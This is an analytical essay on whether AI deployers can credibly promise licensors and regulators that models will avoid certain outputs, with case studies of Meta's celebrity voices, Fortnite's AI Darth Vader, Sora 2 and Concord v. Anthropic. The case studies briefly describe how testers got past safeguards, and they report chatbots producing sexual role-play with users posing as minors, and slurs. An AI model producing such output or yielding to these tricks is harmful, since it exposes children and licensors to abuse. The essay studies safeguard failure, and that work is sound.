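# Can AI deployers credibly promise third parties that a model will never behave in certain ways?

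## What is being promised, and to whom

Companies that deploy AI models often promise outsiders that the model will not do certain things. The outsiders do not run the model, so they rely on the company's word. An actor licenses her voice for a chatbot on condition that the chatbot never uses it in sexual conversation. Meta gave assurances of this kind about the celebrity voices in its assistant. A film studio lets an image generator draw its characters, but not in gory scenes. A bank that buys a customer-service bot wants it never to give investment advice. A regulator accepts a company's commitment that its chatbot will not flirt with children.

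### The parties

A *developer* trains a model. A *deployer*, which may be the same company, offers users a product built on that model. The product is an AI system, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines as one or more models combined with other components, such as user interfaces or content filters. The deployer controls the system, but its control over the model inside varies. A start-up that rents a model over the internet can write the model's instructions and filter its replies, but it usually has little say over how the developer trained the model or when the developer will replace it. A start-up that uses an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) can alter the model however it likes. Anyone else can do the same, so the developer of an open-weight model cannot control what others do with their copies.

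The recipients of these promises are outside this chain. A *licensor* is a person, estate or company that permits the use of a voice, face, character or work on stated conditions. The licensor normally sees none of the conversations in which the product uses the licensed material. A business partner, such as a retailer that puts the deployer's assistant on its own website, may see some of them. A regulator can often demand documents but does not observe the conversations as they happen.

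In the United States, a licensor's control over the use of a voice or face rests largely on the right of publicity. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence Prompts Renewed Consideration of a Federal Right of Publicity* (2024) describes this as the right to prevent unauthorised commercial uses of one's name, image, likeness, voice or other aspects of identity. The right comes from state law and varies by state. One study counted 35 states that recognised it as of 2020, and protection after death lasts 20 years in Virginia and 70 in California. Imitations can infringe the right. Bette Midler won $400,000 after Ford and its advertising agency hired a backup singer to imitate her, according to Rijo's *Explaining right of publicity* (2026). A *digital replica* is a computer-generated imitation of an identifiable person's voice or appearance. The US Copyright Office's definition,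 which the law firm Schwabe quotes, covers recordings and images "digitally created or manipulated to realistically but falsely depict an individual", whether or not that individual agreed. Congress has not enacted a federal right. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously advanced a bill to create one, the NO FAKES Act, in June 2026, according to McDermott's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026). Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

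### Why a model's behaviour is hard to promise

The maker of a calculator app can promise that the app will never show ads, because an engineer can read the code and confirm that nothing in it fetches them. A language model has no line of code for sexual conversation that an engineer could find and delete. When it generates text, almost any sentence has some chance of appearing.

The model generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, a formula turns the scores into probabilities, and a separate routine draws the next token at random using those probabilities. The chosen token is added to the text and the cycle repeats. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) give a toy example of a customer-support agent whose next move is to look up the order with probability 63.7%, escalate the case with probability 20.2%, ask a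 question with probability 14.2%, or deny the request with probability 1.9%. If the deployer has promised that the agent will never deny a request, the promise will very likely hold on any single occasion, but the chance that it holds over a hundred identical requests is only about one in seven.

The deployer can adjust these odds with a setting called temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities. In the same toy case, a lower temperature cuts the chance of a denial to 0.1%, while a higher one raises it to 7.9%. The deployer can also discard all but the few most likely tokens before the draw, which would remove denial altogether in the toy case, where there are only four moves. This does not work in real conversation, because the deployer has to rule out a meaning, which can be worded in any number of ways. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, Hydari and Iqbal calculate, there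 are about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of twenty tokens, so nobody can list the forbidden ones.

Setting the temperature to zero is meant to remove this randomness by making the model always choose the most likely token, but in practice some variation remains. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that at temperature zero GPT-4o mini, a small and by now old OpenAI model, gave differing outputs to repeated prompts roughly a quarter of the time. Part of the cause is how servers process requests. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that grouping one user's request with other people's changes the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding, which can be enough to change which token is chosen. Specially written software can remove this effect and make outputs identical from run to run. But a perfectly repeatable model can still break the promise, and any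 input that makes it do so will do so every time.

Users also choose the inputs. A deployer tests the prompts its staff think of, but many more people then write their own, some of them to defeat the restriction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that a system's performance depends so heavily on the prompts and test examples used that it is difficult to prove with high confidence that the system cannot perform a given task. The passage concerns dangerous capabilities, where a tester can at least hope that the ability is missing. A voice chatbot that has learned ordinary human conversation almost certainly has the ability to talk about sex, so the tester has to show that no input will bring it out. Besides the user's latest message, the input can include the deployer's instructions, the conversation so far, stored memories and documents the system has looked up, so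 a request that the model refuses at the start of a chat may get a different answer two hours into a role-play.

A voice licence may run for years, and few deployers will keep the same model that long. *Stochastic CHAOS* points out that cloud providers may also put a new version behind an old model name without telling anyone. A deployer that rents its model can therefore be relying on test results for a model it no longer uses.

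Against all this, deployers stack up *safeguards*, the measures meant to stop forbidden behaviour, which contracts often call "guardrails". Each works at a different point:

- Training by the developer makes forbidden replies less probable. It seldom makes them impossible.
- System instructions, a text that the deployer places ahead of every conversation, tell the model what to avoid. To the model they are further input, and a user's own text can pull against them.
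- Filters are separate programs. One may screen what the user sends; an *output filter* inspects what the model produces and blocks what it judges forbidden. It can misjudge.
- Account enforcement, meaning warnings and bans, deals with users who keep trying. Much of it comes after the fact.

Layering safeguards is now standard advice. The law firm Wiley, in *Is This Real?* (2026), suggests that companies worried about AI impersonation consider testing before and after launch, input and output guardrails, and tighter acceptable-use policies. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Molchanovskyi and colleagues, 2025) records that three leading developers had recently applied enhanced safeguards to new models. Layering can make failures much rarer. If training lets through one bad request in a thousand, and a filter misses one in a hundred of the resulting replies, then one request in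 100,000 gets past both. That figure assumes the two failures are independent, but a user who writes in slang or code may get past both layers with the same message.

### Four forms of promise

It therefore matters exactly what the deployer promises. In an invented case, an actor named Nora Vance licenses her voice to the maker of a companion app and wants to keep it out of sexual conversation. The company could offer her any of four clauses.

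| Form | What the deployer promises | The clause in Vance's licence |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome guarantee | A stated behaviour will not occur at all | The app will never use Vance's voice in sexual conversation. |
| Rate guarantee | A stated behaviour will occur no more often than a stated rate, under stated conditions of use | In ordinary use by adult subscribers, no more than one conversation in a million in Vance's voice will be sexual. |
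| Safeguard undertaking | Certain protective measures will stay in place, whatever the model then does | The company will run a sexual-content filter on every reply before the app speaks it in Vance's voice. |
| Indemnity | The deployer will cover the other party's losses if a stated event happens | If the app uses Vance's voice in sexual conversation, the company will cover the losses this causes her. |

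When something goes wrong, the company may break some of these clauses and keep others. Suppose that in a year of three million ordinary conversations, one subscriber gets an explicit scene in Vance's voice past the filter. The company has broken the outcome guarantee. It has easily kept the rate guarantee, and it has kept the safeguard undertaking because the filter was running, though it missed the scene. It now owes Vance money under the indemnity, which it breaks only if it fails to pay. Suppose instead that an engineer switches the filter off for a week and, by luck, nobody tries to get such a scene. The company has broken only the safeguard undertaking, and Vance has suffered no harm.

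### A binding promise and an achievable one

An outcome guarantee about a language model can have legal force even though nobody can make the probability of a breach exactly zero. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), the American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes looked at legal duties from the viewpoint of a "bad man" who cares only about what the courts will do to him. For such a man, Holmes wrote, a contractual duty is a prediction that a court will make him pay damages if he fails to perform, "and nothing else".

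Holmes argued in *Lecture VIII* of *The Common Law* (1881) that a person can bind himself to a promise that it will rain tomorrow. Unless public policy intervenes, a court does not generally ask how much power he had over the event. He has taken the risk, and if the day stays dry he pays. Holmes placed such promises on a scale according to how much power the promisor has: none over the rain, some power to persuade another person to paint a picture, and near-certain power to hand over a hundred dollars if he is rich. A deployer that promises how its model will behave is somewhere near the man who promises someone else's painting, because it has strong means of influence but no final control.

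Modern contract law still works broadly this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Contract Law* (2021) explains that liability is strict, so a promisor who took all reasonable care is still liable, outside a few narrow doctrines such as impossibility. A deployer would probably struggle to use those doctrines, because they cover unexpected events and everyone in the industry knows that models misbehave. So the company can validly give Vance the outcome guarantee. She then holds partly a forecast about the model and partly something like an insurance policy, and the policy can be good even if the forecast is unreliable. Conversely, a blog post may accurately describe filters that the company runs and still give Vance no contract to sue on.

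Many philosophers dislike Holmes's account. Charles Fried holds that contract law enforces the moral duty to keep promises and that keeping them is an end in itself. Seana Shiffrin criticises contract law where it departs from the morality of promising. The most contentious issue is what economists call efficient breach. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a seller has promised a widget for $10 to a buyer who values it at $15, and a second buyer offers $16. The seller does best to sell to the second buyer, pay the first $5 in damages and keep the extra dollar. Similarly, if looser filtering earns the app more than it would owe Vance in damages, a company of Holmes's bad men will loosen the filter. Holmes allowed an exception for the relatively few cases in which a court will issue an injunction and punish anyone who disobeys it. One can agree with Fried about the morality and still keep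 the distinction, because a sincere promisor has no more control over the next token than a cynical one.

### Three tests of credibility

A promise can bind the deployer and still be of little use to the person who receives it. Its credibility depends on whether the deployer can keep it, whether the recipient can tell if the deployer breaks it, and whether the deployer would lose enough by breaking it to be deterred.

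Whether the deployer can keep the promise is mostly a matter of engineering. The deployer can keep the outcome guarantee only if something in the system makes a sexual reply in Vance's voice impossible, not just rare. Engineers use the word *verification* for showing that a system meets its specification, and the *Singapore Consensus* explains it as the question "did I build the system right?" Nobody can answer that until someone specifies what counts as sexual conversation. The safeguard undertaking is far easier to keep, since the company itself runs the filter.

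The promise that is easiest for the company to keep can be the hardest for Vance to check. Subscribers talk to the app in private, so she will probably learn of an explicit conversation only if someone posts a recording or a journalist investigates. That would give her some evidence, though a poor guide to how often such conversations happen. If the company quietly switches off a filter, however, there may be no trace outside its own servers.

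The expected cost of a breach depends on how likely it is to be detected. Suppose the licence sets a payment of $100,000 for each breach and Vance finds out about one breach in fifty. A breach then costs the company $2,000 on average, and if preventing one would lose it more than that in cancelled subscriptions, the payment will not change its behaviour. Bad publicity and other actors' reluctance to sign add to the company's losses. Holmes asked how, from the bad man's point of view, a fine differs from a tax of the same amount on the same act. For a company that can predict and afford the payment, the difference may be very small.

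## Licensed voices and faces that broke their restrictions

In three disputes in 2025, an AI product used a famous performer's voice or face in ways that the company behind it had said it would prevent. Meta had paid several performers to use their voices. The family of the late James Earl Jones had given its approval to Epic Games, the publisher of the video game Fortnite. OpenAI's video generator depicted the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent.

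### Meta's celebrity voices

Meta AI, the assistant inside Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, can speak in several voices. Meta licensed some of these from celebrities, including the actors Judi Dench and Kristen Bell and the wrestler turned actor John Cena. eWeek reports five such licences as of September 2024, while heise online's *Meta AI* reports seven.

*Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (The Wall Street Journal, 2025) reports that the deals were worth up to seven figures. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Meta had assured the performers it would prevent the use of their voices in sexually explicit discussions. *Meta changes AI chatbots* (Nusca, 2025) states that the contracts themselves restricted such use, but it was summarising the newspaper's report, and the contracts are not public. The assurance may be a binding clause or something a Meta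 manager said during the negotiations.

Users could choose a celebrity voice as a setting on Meta's general assistant, which Meta barred from producing explicit content except in romantic role-play. The Wall Street Journal's sources traced the exemption to a 2023 contest at Defcon, a hacker conference, where competitors tried to make various companies' chatbots misbehave. Meta's chatbot was much harder to provoke than its rivals, but also duller. Product managers then told staff that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was upset that the team was being too cautious, and the team loosened the limits. A Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted adding safeguards. To keep its promise to the performers, Meta then needed a stricter rule for licensed voices. The newspaper does not report whether Meta had one before the tests.

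The newspaper began its tests in January 2025, after hearing that Meta staff were worried. Over several months, its reporters posed as users of different ages and held hundreds of conversations with Meta AI and with chatbots that users had built on the same technology. Some of the accounts were registered on Instagram as belonging to 13-year-olds, and some testers began by stating their age and school grade. The assistant often refused or steered the scene towards something tamer, such as building a snowman, but testers could regularly get past this by asking it to return to the previous scene.

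The assistant was no more restrained in the licensed voices than in the others. In Cena's voice, it went through a graphic sexual scenario with a user who had said she was 14. In another chat, it narrated Cena's arrest for statutory rape and the end of his wrestling career. In Bell's voice, it played Princess Anna, her character in Disney's *Frozen*. Information Age quotes it telling a 12-year-old boy in that role-play that their love was "pure and innocent".

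After the Anna scene, Disney said it had never authorised Meta to put its characters in inappropriate scenarios and demanded that Meta stop at once. Meta had paid to use Bell's voice but not the character of Anna, which Bell had no power to license. Users could still get the voice to play Anna just by asking.

Meta called the testing manipulative and unrepresentative of how most people use AI companions. A spokesman described the use as "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical", and spoke of people who "spend hours manipulating our products". The complaint about representativeness is partly fair, because the reporters were looking for failures and their transcripts cannot show how often real users have such conversations. It would be a serious defence if Meta had promised the performers only that such conversations would be rare in ordinary use. But Meta reportedly assured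 them that it would prevent explicit use, so it is a weak defence to say that such use is rare.

The word "hypothetical" is harder to defend. One Meta employee had written in an internal note that the company's own testers could get inappropriate content "within a few prompts", even after telling the assistant they were 13. People familiar with the work also told The Wall Street Journal that most people used Meta's AI personas for "companionship", often with romantic overtones. That finding covers all personas, and nobody has published a figure for the celebrity voices alone. But heise online reports that Meta AI has 700 million monthly users, so if one in 100,000 of them tried a sexual scene in a licensed voice in a given month, that would be 7,000 people.

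Meta nevertheless changed the product. It blocked accounts registered to minors from sexual role-play with the main assistant, and it "sharply curbed" rather than ended explicit audio in the licensed voices. Romantic role-play remained available to adults. In the newspaper's last tests before publication, Meta AI still often produced such role-play when the user claimed to be underage. Bell's spokesman declined to comment, and representatives of Cena and Dench did not respond.

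Later pressure on Meta came mostly on behalf of children. The South Carolina Attorney General (2025) posted a letter to the company, dated 27 May 2025, that cited the newspaper's findings. Georgetown Law's *AI Companions & Harms to Children* (2025) recounts that in August Reuters published an investigation of Meta's chatbot guidelines. By October, Meta was announcing new parental controls and limiting teenagers' Instagram accounts to roughly PG-13 content, according to Fortune (2025).

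### Darth Vader in Fortnite

On 16 May 2025 Epic added a Darth Vader who could talk with players in the voice of James Earl Jones, who played him in the *Star Wars* films and died in 2024. Jones had reportedly signed over the AI rights to his voice. His family said they hoped the character would let old and new fans enjoy Vader. The most specific public promise about the feature came from Disney, which owns *Star Wars*. It announced that it and Epic had built the feature with a focus on safety, "ensuring that creators, Disney IP, and players are protected".

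Players who defeated Vader could recruit him to their squad and speak to him through a microphone. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model, wrote his replies, and a second model turned them into speech. PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025) identifies the second model as ElevenLabs' Flash v2.5.

Epic set strict limits on Fortnite's AI Darth Vader from the start. A company representative told Game File that staff had written system instructions and filters to block replies that broke the game's community rules (*AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up*). Someone who examined the game's code found bans on romantic and sexual language, politics, negative body image and human trafficking, among other subjects. Kotaku also lists gambling and V-Bucks, the game's currency. Younger children needed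 a parent's permission to talk to Vader, and he would eventually abandon a player who kept provoking him.

PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* gives the times, all Eastern:

| Time on 16 May | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:00 | The update goes live |
| By 8:30 | A clip circulates of Vader swearing at the streamer Loserfruit |
| About 9:10 | A player posts a clip of Vader saying a homophobic slur |
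| 11:19 | Epic announces a fix for the swearing and says "this shouldn't happen again" |

Both clips came from simple tricks. Loserfruit swore at Vader while demanding to know what he ate, and he repeated the swear words when he scolded her for them. The other player asked about British slang for cigarettes, which includes a word that is also a slur against gay men. PC Gamer mentions a third trick, the old prank name "Mike Hawk", which is obscene only when spoken aloud, so a program that checks only the text of a reply would probably miss it.

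Epic told Kotaku's reporter that it had pushed the first fix within 30 minutes of the swearing, according to a statement printed in GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader*. If so, the fix was in place by about 9:00, before the slur clip appeared, though the player may have recorded that clip earlier. The slur had been online for two hours when Epic made its 11:19 announcement. Epic then issued a second fix and explained that Vader had been answering a prompt about "carcinogens". Taylor-Hill wrote in *Epic is Rushing To Patch AI Darth Vader Slurs in Fortnite* that the patching was "proving tricky", and Kotaku reported that players kept finding ways to make Vader say slurs after the swearing fix.

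If Epic's "this shouldn't happen again" meant that Vader would no longer repeat that player's swear words, the statement may have held up. But the Jones family presumably cared about any offensive language in Jones's voice, and in that sense the statement was wrong when Epic made it. A hotfix deals with prompts that staff have already seen, and players can always write new ones.

A few weeks later, Epic executive Saxs Persson described the company's approach more modestly. Peters, in *A lot more AI characters are coming to Fortnite*, quotes him: "We do our best job on day one", followed by fixes "as fast as we can". Epic could plausibly keep a promise like that. Half an hour is a quick repair, but it does little about a clip that thousands of people have already shared.

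Some of what Vader said would also have passed any filter for bad language. In one clip that Game File describes, he stood near an officially licensed Jeep in the game and told a player that the Force was a far more potent ally than any Jeep Wrangler. The line is harmless and in character, but it is not what a carmaker hopes to hear in a game that features its product.

Nobody outside Epic can tell how often Vader broke its restrictions, and Epic may not know either. Disney said the system stored neither audio nor transcripts of the conversations. This protects players' privacy, but it means the only evidence of a breach is what players chose to record or report.

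The formal dispute that followed was about jobs. On 19 May the actors' union SAG-AFTRA filed a charge against Llama Productions, an Epic subsidiary, with the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that handles unfair labour practice complaints. The union alleged that Llama had used AI-generated voices to replace its members' work without giving notice or bargaining (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). In a separate statement, SAG-AFTRA welcomed estates' control over digital replicas but pointed out that its members had been voicing Vader in games until then. *SAG-AFTRA Strikes Back*, by the law firm Proskauer, also interprets the union's objection as being to the process, not the technology. Gaming Amigos' *SAG-AFTRA Reportedly Drops Complaint Against Fortnite Over AI Darth Vader Voice* (2025) reports that the union withdrew the charge by the end of July, after reaching a new agreement with game companies,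 but the report is based on social media posts that neither side had confirmed.

Epic later offered the technology to people who build their own Fortnite games. When it unveiled that feature in April 2026, the characters ran on a newer Gemini model, according to Carcasole's *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Over AI Darth Vader In Fortnite*. Epic Games' documentation for the feature, *LLM Conversations in Unreal Editor for Fortnite*, describes language models that Epic hosts itself. According to the same document, Epic receives a text log of a conversation when a player reports a character, and otherwise keeps no transcript.

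### Bryan Cranston and Sora 2

At the end of September 2025, OpenAI gave a limited group of invited users access to Sora 2, which made short videos with sound from a user's description. The *Sora 2 System Card*, the safety document released with it, named nonconsensual use of likeness as a risk.

OpenAI carefully worded its public assurances to describe an effort. Its *Launching Sora responsibly* describes guardrails "intended to ensure" that the product used people's likenesses with their consent, and says that OpenAI would "take measures to block depictions of public figures". A joint statement three weeks later was firmer, saying that OpenAI's policy had "from the start" required performers to opt in before anyone could use their voice or likeness. eWeek's *OpenAI's Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character* explains that the opposite rule applied to fictional characters at launch,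 when studios had to opt out.

Sora enforced consent through a feature first called cameos and later characters. Users could add their own face and voice, decide who else could use them, and withdraw permission at any time. This gave enrolled users real control, but Cranston had not enrolled, so his protection depended entirely on the separate block on public figures. OpenAI had also restricted uploads of all video and of photorealistic images of people. Users therefore probably generated Cranston's likeness with written prompts alone, relying on what the model had learned about him in training, though the press reports do not describe the prompts.

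The block failed, and the invited users made videos with Cranston's face and voice. OpenAI did not announce this. According to TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*, Cranston told SAG-AFTRA, and the union and the big talent agencies raised the problem with OpenAI.

OpenAI, Cranston, the union, two talent agencies and the agents' trade association issued the joint statement on 20 October. Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025) reproduces it. OpenAI expressed regret for "these unintentional generations" and said it had strengthened its guardrails. OpenAI did not intend to generate Cranston's likeness, but the users who typed the prompts presumably did. The company also promised to answer complaints "expeditiously", according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity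 Deepfake Concerns* (2025). A few days earlier, OpenAI had tightened its restrictions on historical figures after complaints from the family of Martin Luther King Jr.

A complaints process helps performers only if somebody finds the video. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who runs SAG-AFTRA, told NPR that rightsholders could not feasibly find every use of their material (MPR News, 2025). Cranston is famous and has the support of a union and an agency, but an actor with a few television credits might never hear about the video.

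OpenAI's promise did not become much firmer afterwards. Its later safety page, *Creating with Sora safely*, still described "measures to block" public figures. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* notes that OpenAI's published summary of its safeguards included no outside data on how well they worked.

### Which failures were avoidable

Meta's case is the clearest example of a bad choice. The company reportedly promised to keep certain voices out of sexual conversations, then offered them on an assistant it had deliberately allowed to have such conversations. Staff had warned about the loosened rules, but Meta tightened the restrictions on the licensed voices only after a newspaper contacted it. It could have done so before launch, most simply by disabling romantic role-play whenever a user picked a celebrity voice. Failures would probably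 have been much rarer, though some would have remained, because a model can misclassify a scene and a determined user can get it to return to one it has refused.

Epic's experience somewhat supports that guess. It banned sexual talk from the first day, and the launch-day clips that reached the press show swearing, slurs and odd remarks but no explicit sex scenes. The comparison is loose because Epic's critics had hours to test the system, compared with the newspaper's months, and most of the players wanted a laugh.

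The slurs are harder to blame on carelessness. People have long tricked chatbots into repeating rude words or saying ones with an innocent second meaning, and longer testing should have caught both tricks. But Fortnite's millions of players would have found others. Once Epic decided to let a beloved character improvise with the public in an all-ages game, some offensive output in Jones's voice was close to certain, however good the filters.

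OpenAI's failure falls somewhere between the other two. An invitation-only release is a sensible way to find faults while the audience is small, and this one exposed one. But the company had named the risk in advance and still admitted users with a block that missed a very well-known television actor. If people got Cranston by typing his name, that was sloppy, but the problem is much harder if they described a bald chemistry teacher who cooks drugs in the desert, because the system then has to recognise the face of a person the prompt doesn't name.

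Meta's licensors could not easily discover a breach themselves. The company's testers had seen the assistant break its rules well before the newspaper published, but there is no public evidence that anyone told Cena, Bell or Dench. Vader's swearing came out within 90 minutes because the players who caused it wanted an audience, which a subscriber in a private sexual chat usually does not want.

Because the contracts are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether Meta or Epic broke a binding promise, which is the most important legal question. If Meta's licences rule out "sexually explicit" use, they may still allow a long kissing scene in Dench's voice. If they require only reasonable efforts, Meta could argue that it made them, though the role-play exemption would be awkward to explain. The performers' silence is little help, since it could reflect a private settlement, a confidentiality clause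 or reluctance to discuss the subject in public. Outsiders also do not know whether Disney or the Jones family could have ordered Epic to remove Vader from the game that morning. Cranston had not granted OpenAI a licence that it could break, and the joint statement set no deadline for OpenAI to meet.

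## How the restriction is worded

People can disagree about whether a long kissing scene breaks a ban on "sexually explicit" use. A ban on forty listed words avoids this problem, because anyone can search the model's output for them.

### Form and meaning

A *form-based* restriction defines forbidden output by features that a program can check mechanically, such as a word, a name typed into a prompt, or the number of lines copied from a song. A *meaning-based* restriction defines it by what it would convey to a person or the effect it would have. Restrictions on "sexual context", "political commentary" and "harmful content" are meaning-based.

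A restriction based on meaning needs a judge, either a person or a program, to read the rest of the conversation and decide what is going on. For example, "Take it off slowly" could be advice about removing a sticking plaster or a line in a sexual role-play. Because the words are identical, no test of the words alone can allow one and block the other.

Lists of banned words block harmless uses and miss content they were meant to stop. They let through "Mike Hawk", the prank name from Fortnite, which sounds obscene when said aloud. If a studio bans the word "gun" for a cartoon rabbit, the rabbit can't mention glue guns but can still describe a metal tube for firing bullets. Licensors tend to write down what they fear, which is nearly always a meaning rather than a particular word.

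In practice, a reply can be judged against a meaning-based restriction several times, and the judgments may well differ. First, an output filter blocks or passes the reply in a fraction of a second. The filter is usually a statistical model trained on examples that people have labelled, so it only estimates how those people would have labelled this reply. For some policies, theorists have proved that no program can get every case right. If a recording surfaces, a manager at the deployer decides whether to apologise or argue. If the dispute reaches a court, someone who has never used the app decides again, perhaps years later.

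If a licence doesn't say how to decide what counts as a breach, the filter's results will be used from day to day. The licensor is worse off if the licence defines a breach as whatever the filter flags. The app blocks everything flagged, so anything that gets through is permitted by definition, and the deployer could truthfully report no breaches in a year of explicit conversations.

Some restrictions that look form-based take judgment to apply. A ban on "Darth Vader" is easy to enforce against prompts that contain the name. But if a user asks an image generator for a tall man in a black cape and helmet who breathes through a machine, somebody has to decide whether the result is Vader.

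### Sora's restrictions in ordinary language

OpenAI tried letting each person write their own restriction. At first, people who used Sora 2's consent feature to let others use their faces had almost no say over the resulting videos. According to 9to5Mac's *When people create Sora deepfakes of you, you can now set limits*, some users made videos of people voicing political views opposite to those they actually held. In October 2025, Bill Peebles, who led Sora, announced a settings box where people could type instructions for videos that others made with their likeness. His examples were "don't put me in videos that involve political commentary" and "don't let me say this word."

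Banning a word is form-based, or close to it. Software can transcribe the video's soundtrack and search for the word, and two listeners will nearly always agree on whether it is there. The ban on political commentary depends entirely on interpretation. It might cover a video of someone cheering at a Pride parade, or complaining about the price of eggs a week before an election. A city councillor and a teenager could type the same sentence and mean different things by it. Users typed both kinds of instruction into the same box, and Peebles's examples gave them no indication that a word ban was likely to work much better than a ban on political commentary.

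The design is free to use, needs no lawyer, and lets people rule out things that no standard policy would cover. A vegan, for example, can ask never to appear eating a steak. But the system that makes the video also has to interpret the instruction, and the person who wrote it has no say in how it does so. Peebles told users they could give Sora instructions, but he did not promise that Sora would follow them. He also said, in 9to5Mac's paraphrase, that the company was working to make the feature more robust, which implies that it was not yet robust enough.

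### The lyrics stipulation in Concord v. Anthropic

One real promise about a model's output is public in full because it came out of a lawsuit. In October 2023 a group of music publishers, including Concord, ABKCO and several Universal companies, sued Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, alleging that it had trained Claude on their lyrics and that Claude reproduced the lyrics for users. They also asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case is pending. The two sides settled one part of that request in Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025), an agreement that became a court order when Judge Eumi Lee signed it on 2 January 2025.

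| Subject | What Anthropic agreed | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Existing products | To maintain its "already implemented Guardrails" | What those guardrails are |
| New models and products | To apply guardrails to text input and output "in a manner consistent with" the existing ones | Whether that means the same methods or the same results |
| Changes | To make none that "materially diminish the efficacy of the Guardrails" | How to measure efficacy, and from what starting point |
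| Complaints | To respond "expeditiously", investigate, and state in writing when and how it will fix the problem, or that it will not | Any deadline |
| Enforcement | To let the court enforce the agreement "by all lawful and appropriate means" | How the publishers would find out about a breach |

Anthropic promises safeguards, but it never promises that Claude will not output lyrics. Even the guardrails are defined cautiously, as measures by which Anthropic "asserts that it seeks to prevent" infringing outputs. The promise is still fairly strong because it covers future models and has the force of a court order, which even Holmes's "bad man," who cares only about legal consequences, would have reason to fear.

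The clause on changes would probably cause the most argument. Suppose the guardrails stopped 98% of attempts to get lyrics in January 2025, and a redesigned version stops 95%. Anthropic could say that efficacy has fallen by about 3%, which sounds immaterial, while the publishers could say that two and a half times as many attempts now succeed. Both descriptions would be correct, and the stipulation gives the court no way to choose between them. It also records no starting figure, so the parties would first have to reconstruct how well the guardrails worked when they signed.

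If a later Claude has memorised more songs, more lyrics may get past guardrails of the same design, and Anthropic could plausibly say that it has applied the guardrails consistently. The clause on new products mentions only text, so an assistant that sang the lyrics might fall outside it.

Under the complaint procedure, the publishers can write to Anthropic at any time while the case is pending if the guardrails are failing to stop output that reproduces their lyrics, even in part, or creates derivative works from them. Anthropic must investigate, but it may decline to fix anything as long as it says so clearly. A written refusal is still useful to the publishers because it gives them something definite to take to the judge, and the stipulation preserves their right to seek a quick hearing.

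Accounts of the case up to autumn 2026 mention no such complaint. The publishers may never have sent one, or the letters may have stayed private. They had material for one, since Music Business Worldwide's *UMG, Concord, and ABKCO file new motion* (2026) reports that in March 2026 they told the court the guardrails "have not prevented all outputs that reproduce Publishers' lyrics". They cited "American Girl", "Dog Days Are Over" and "White Christmas" among the songs whose lyrics Claude had produced since the lawsuit began. A lapse does not by itself breach the stipulation, though any lapse after the signing would have breached an outcome guarantee. The publishers instead offered the lapses as evidence of copyright infringement.

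#### Whose prompts count

The stipulation does not address whether it matters who typed the prompt, a question the lawsuit has also raised. In March 2025 Judge Lee dismissed the claims that Anthropic was responsible for its users' infringement, but allowed the plaintiffs to refile them. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains that it was not enough to allege that unidentified users might prompt Claude for lyrics.

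In their amended complaint, the publishers alleged that the guardrails notified Anthropic whenever a user asked for the publishers' lyrics, and that Anthropic had studied cases in which the guardrails failed. In October 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted in its *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025) that these allegations, if true, would show that Anthropic knew of specific infringements. Anthropic denied the allegations, and the court did not have to decide at that stage whether they were true.

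PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) reports that the publishers dropped those claims in April 2026, the night before Anthropic filed its main brief. In that brief, Anthropic argued that whoever prompts Claude is the direct infringer, and that the publishers' own agents had prompted many of the disputed outputs. The publishers replied in August that the guardrails prove Anthropic controls what Claude produces, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026).

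If a company runs safeguards and keeps records of their failures, its opponents can use both as evidence of knowledge and control. The stipulation partly protects against this by providing that nothing in it counts as an admission of liability. Anthropic's argument also gives licensors reason to worry, because if a licensor tests a product and finds a breach, the deployer may say the breach doesn't count because the licensor caused it.

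#### The injunction the judge refused

Judge Lee denied the rest of the publishers' request, which was to stop Anthropic from training future models on lyrics "to compositions owned or controlled by Publishers", as quoted in Farella Braun + Martel's *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims*. The complaint named 500 songs, but the publishers controlled millions and kept acquiring more, so the restriction lacked the fixed list that should have made it easy to apply. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Beats Publishers' Injunction Bid in AI Music Suit* (2025), Lee called the scope "elusive and poorly defined" and noted that the publishers could not tell her how many songs it covered.

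Vagueness was one problem. Sookman (2025), in *AI copyright litigation recent legal developments*, explains that the publishers also failed to show irreparable harm, meaning harm that money could not later put right. Much of the reputational damage they described came from Claude's outputs, such as mangled lyrics and missing credits, and the judge observed that the stipulation had already dealt with outputs. By accepting the guardrail promise, the publishers had lost the use of some of their best evidence in the remaining dispute.

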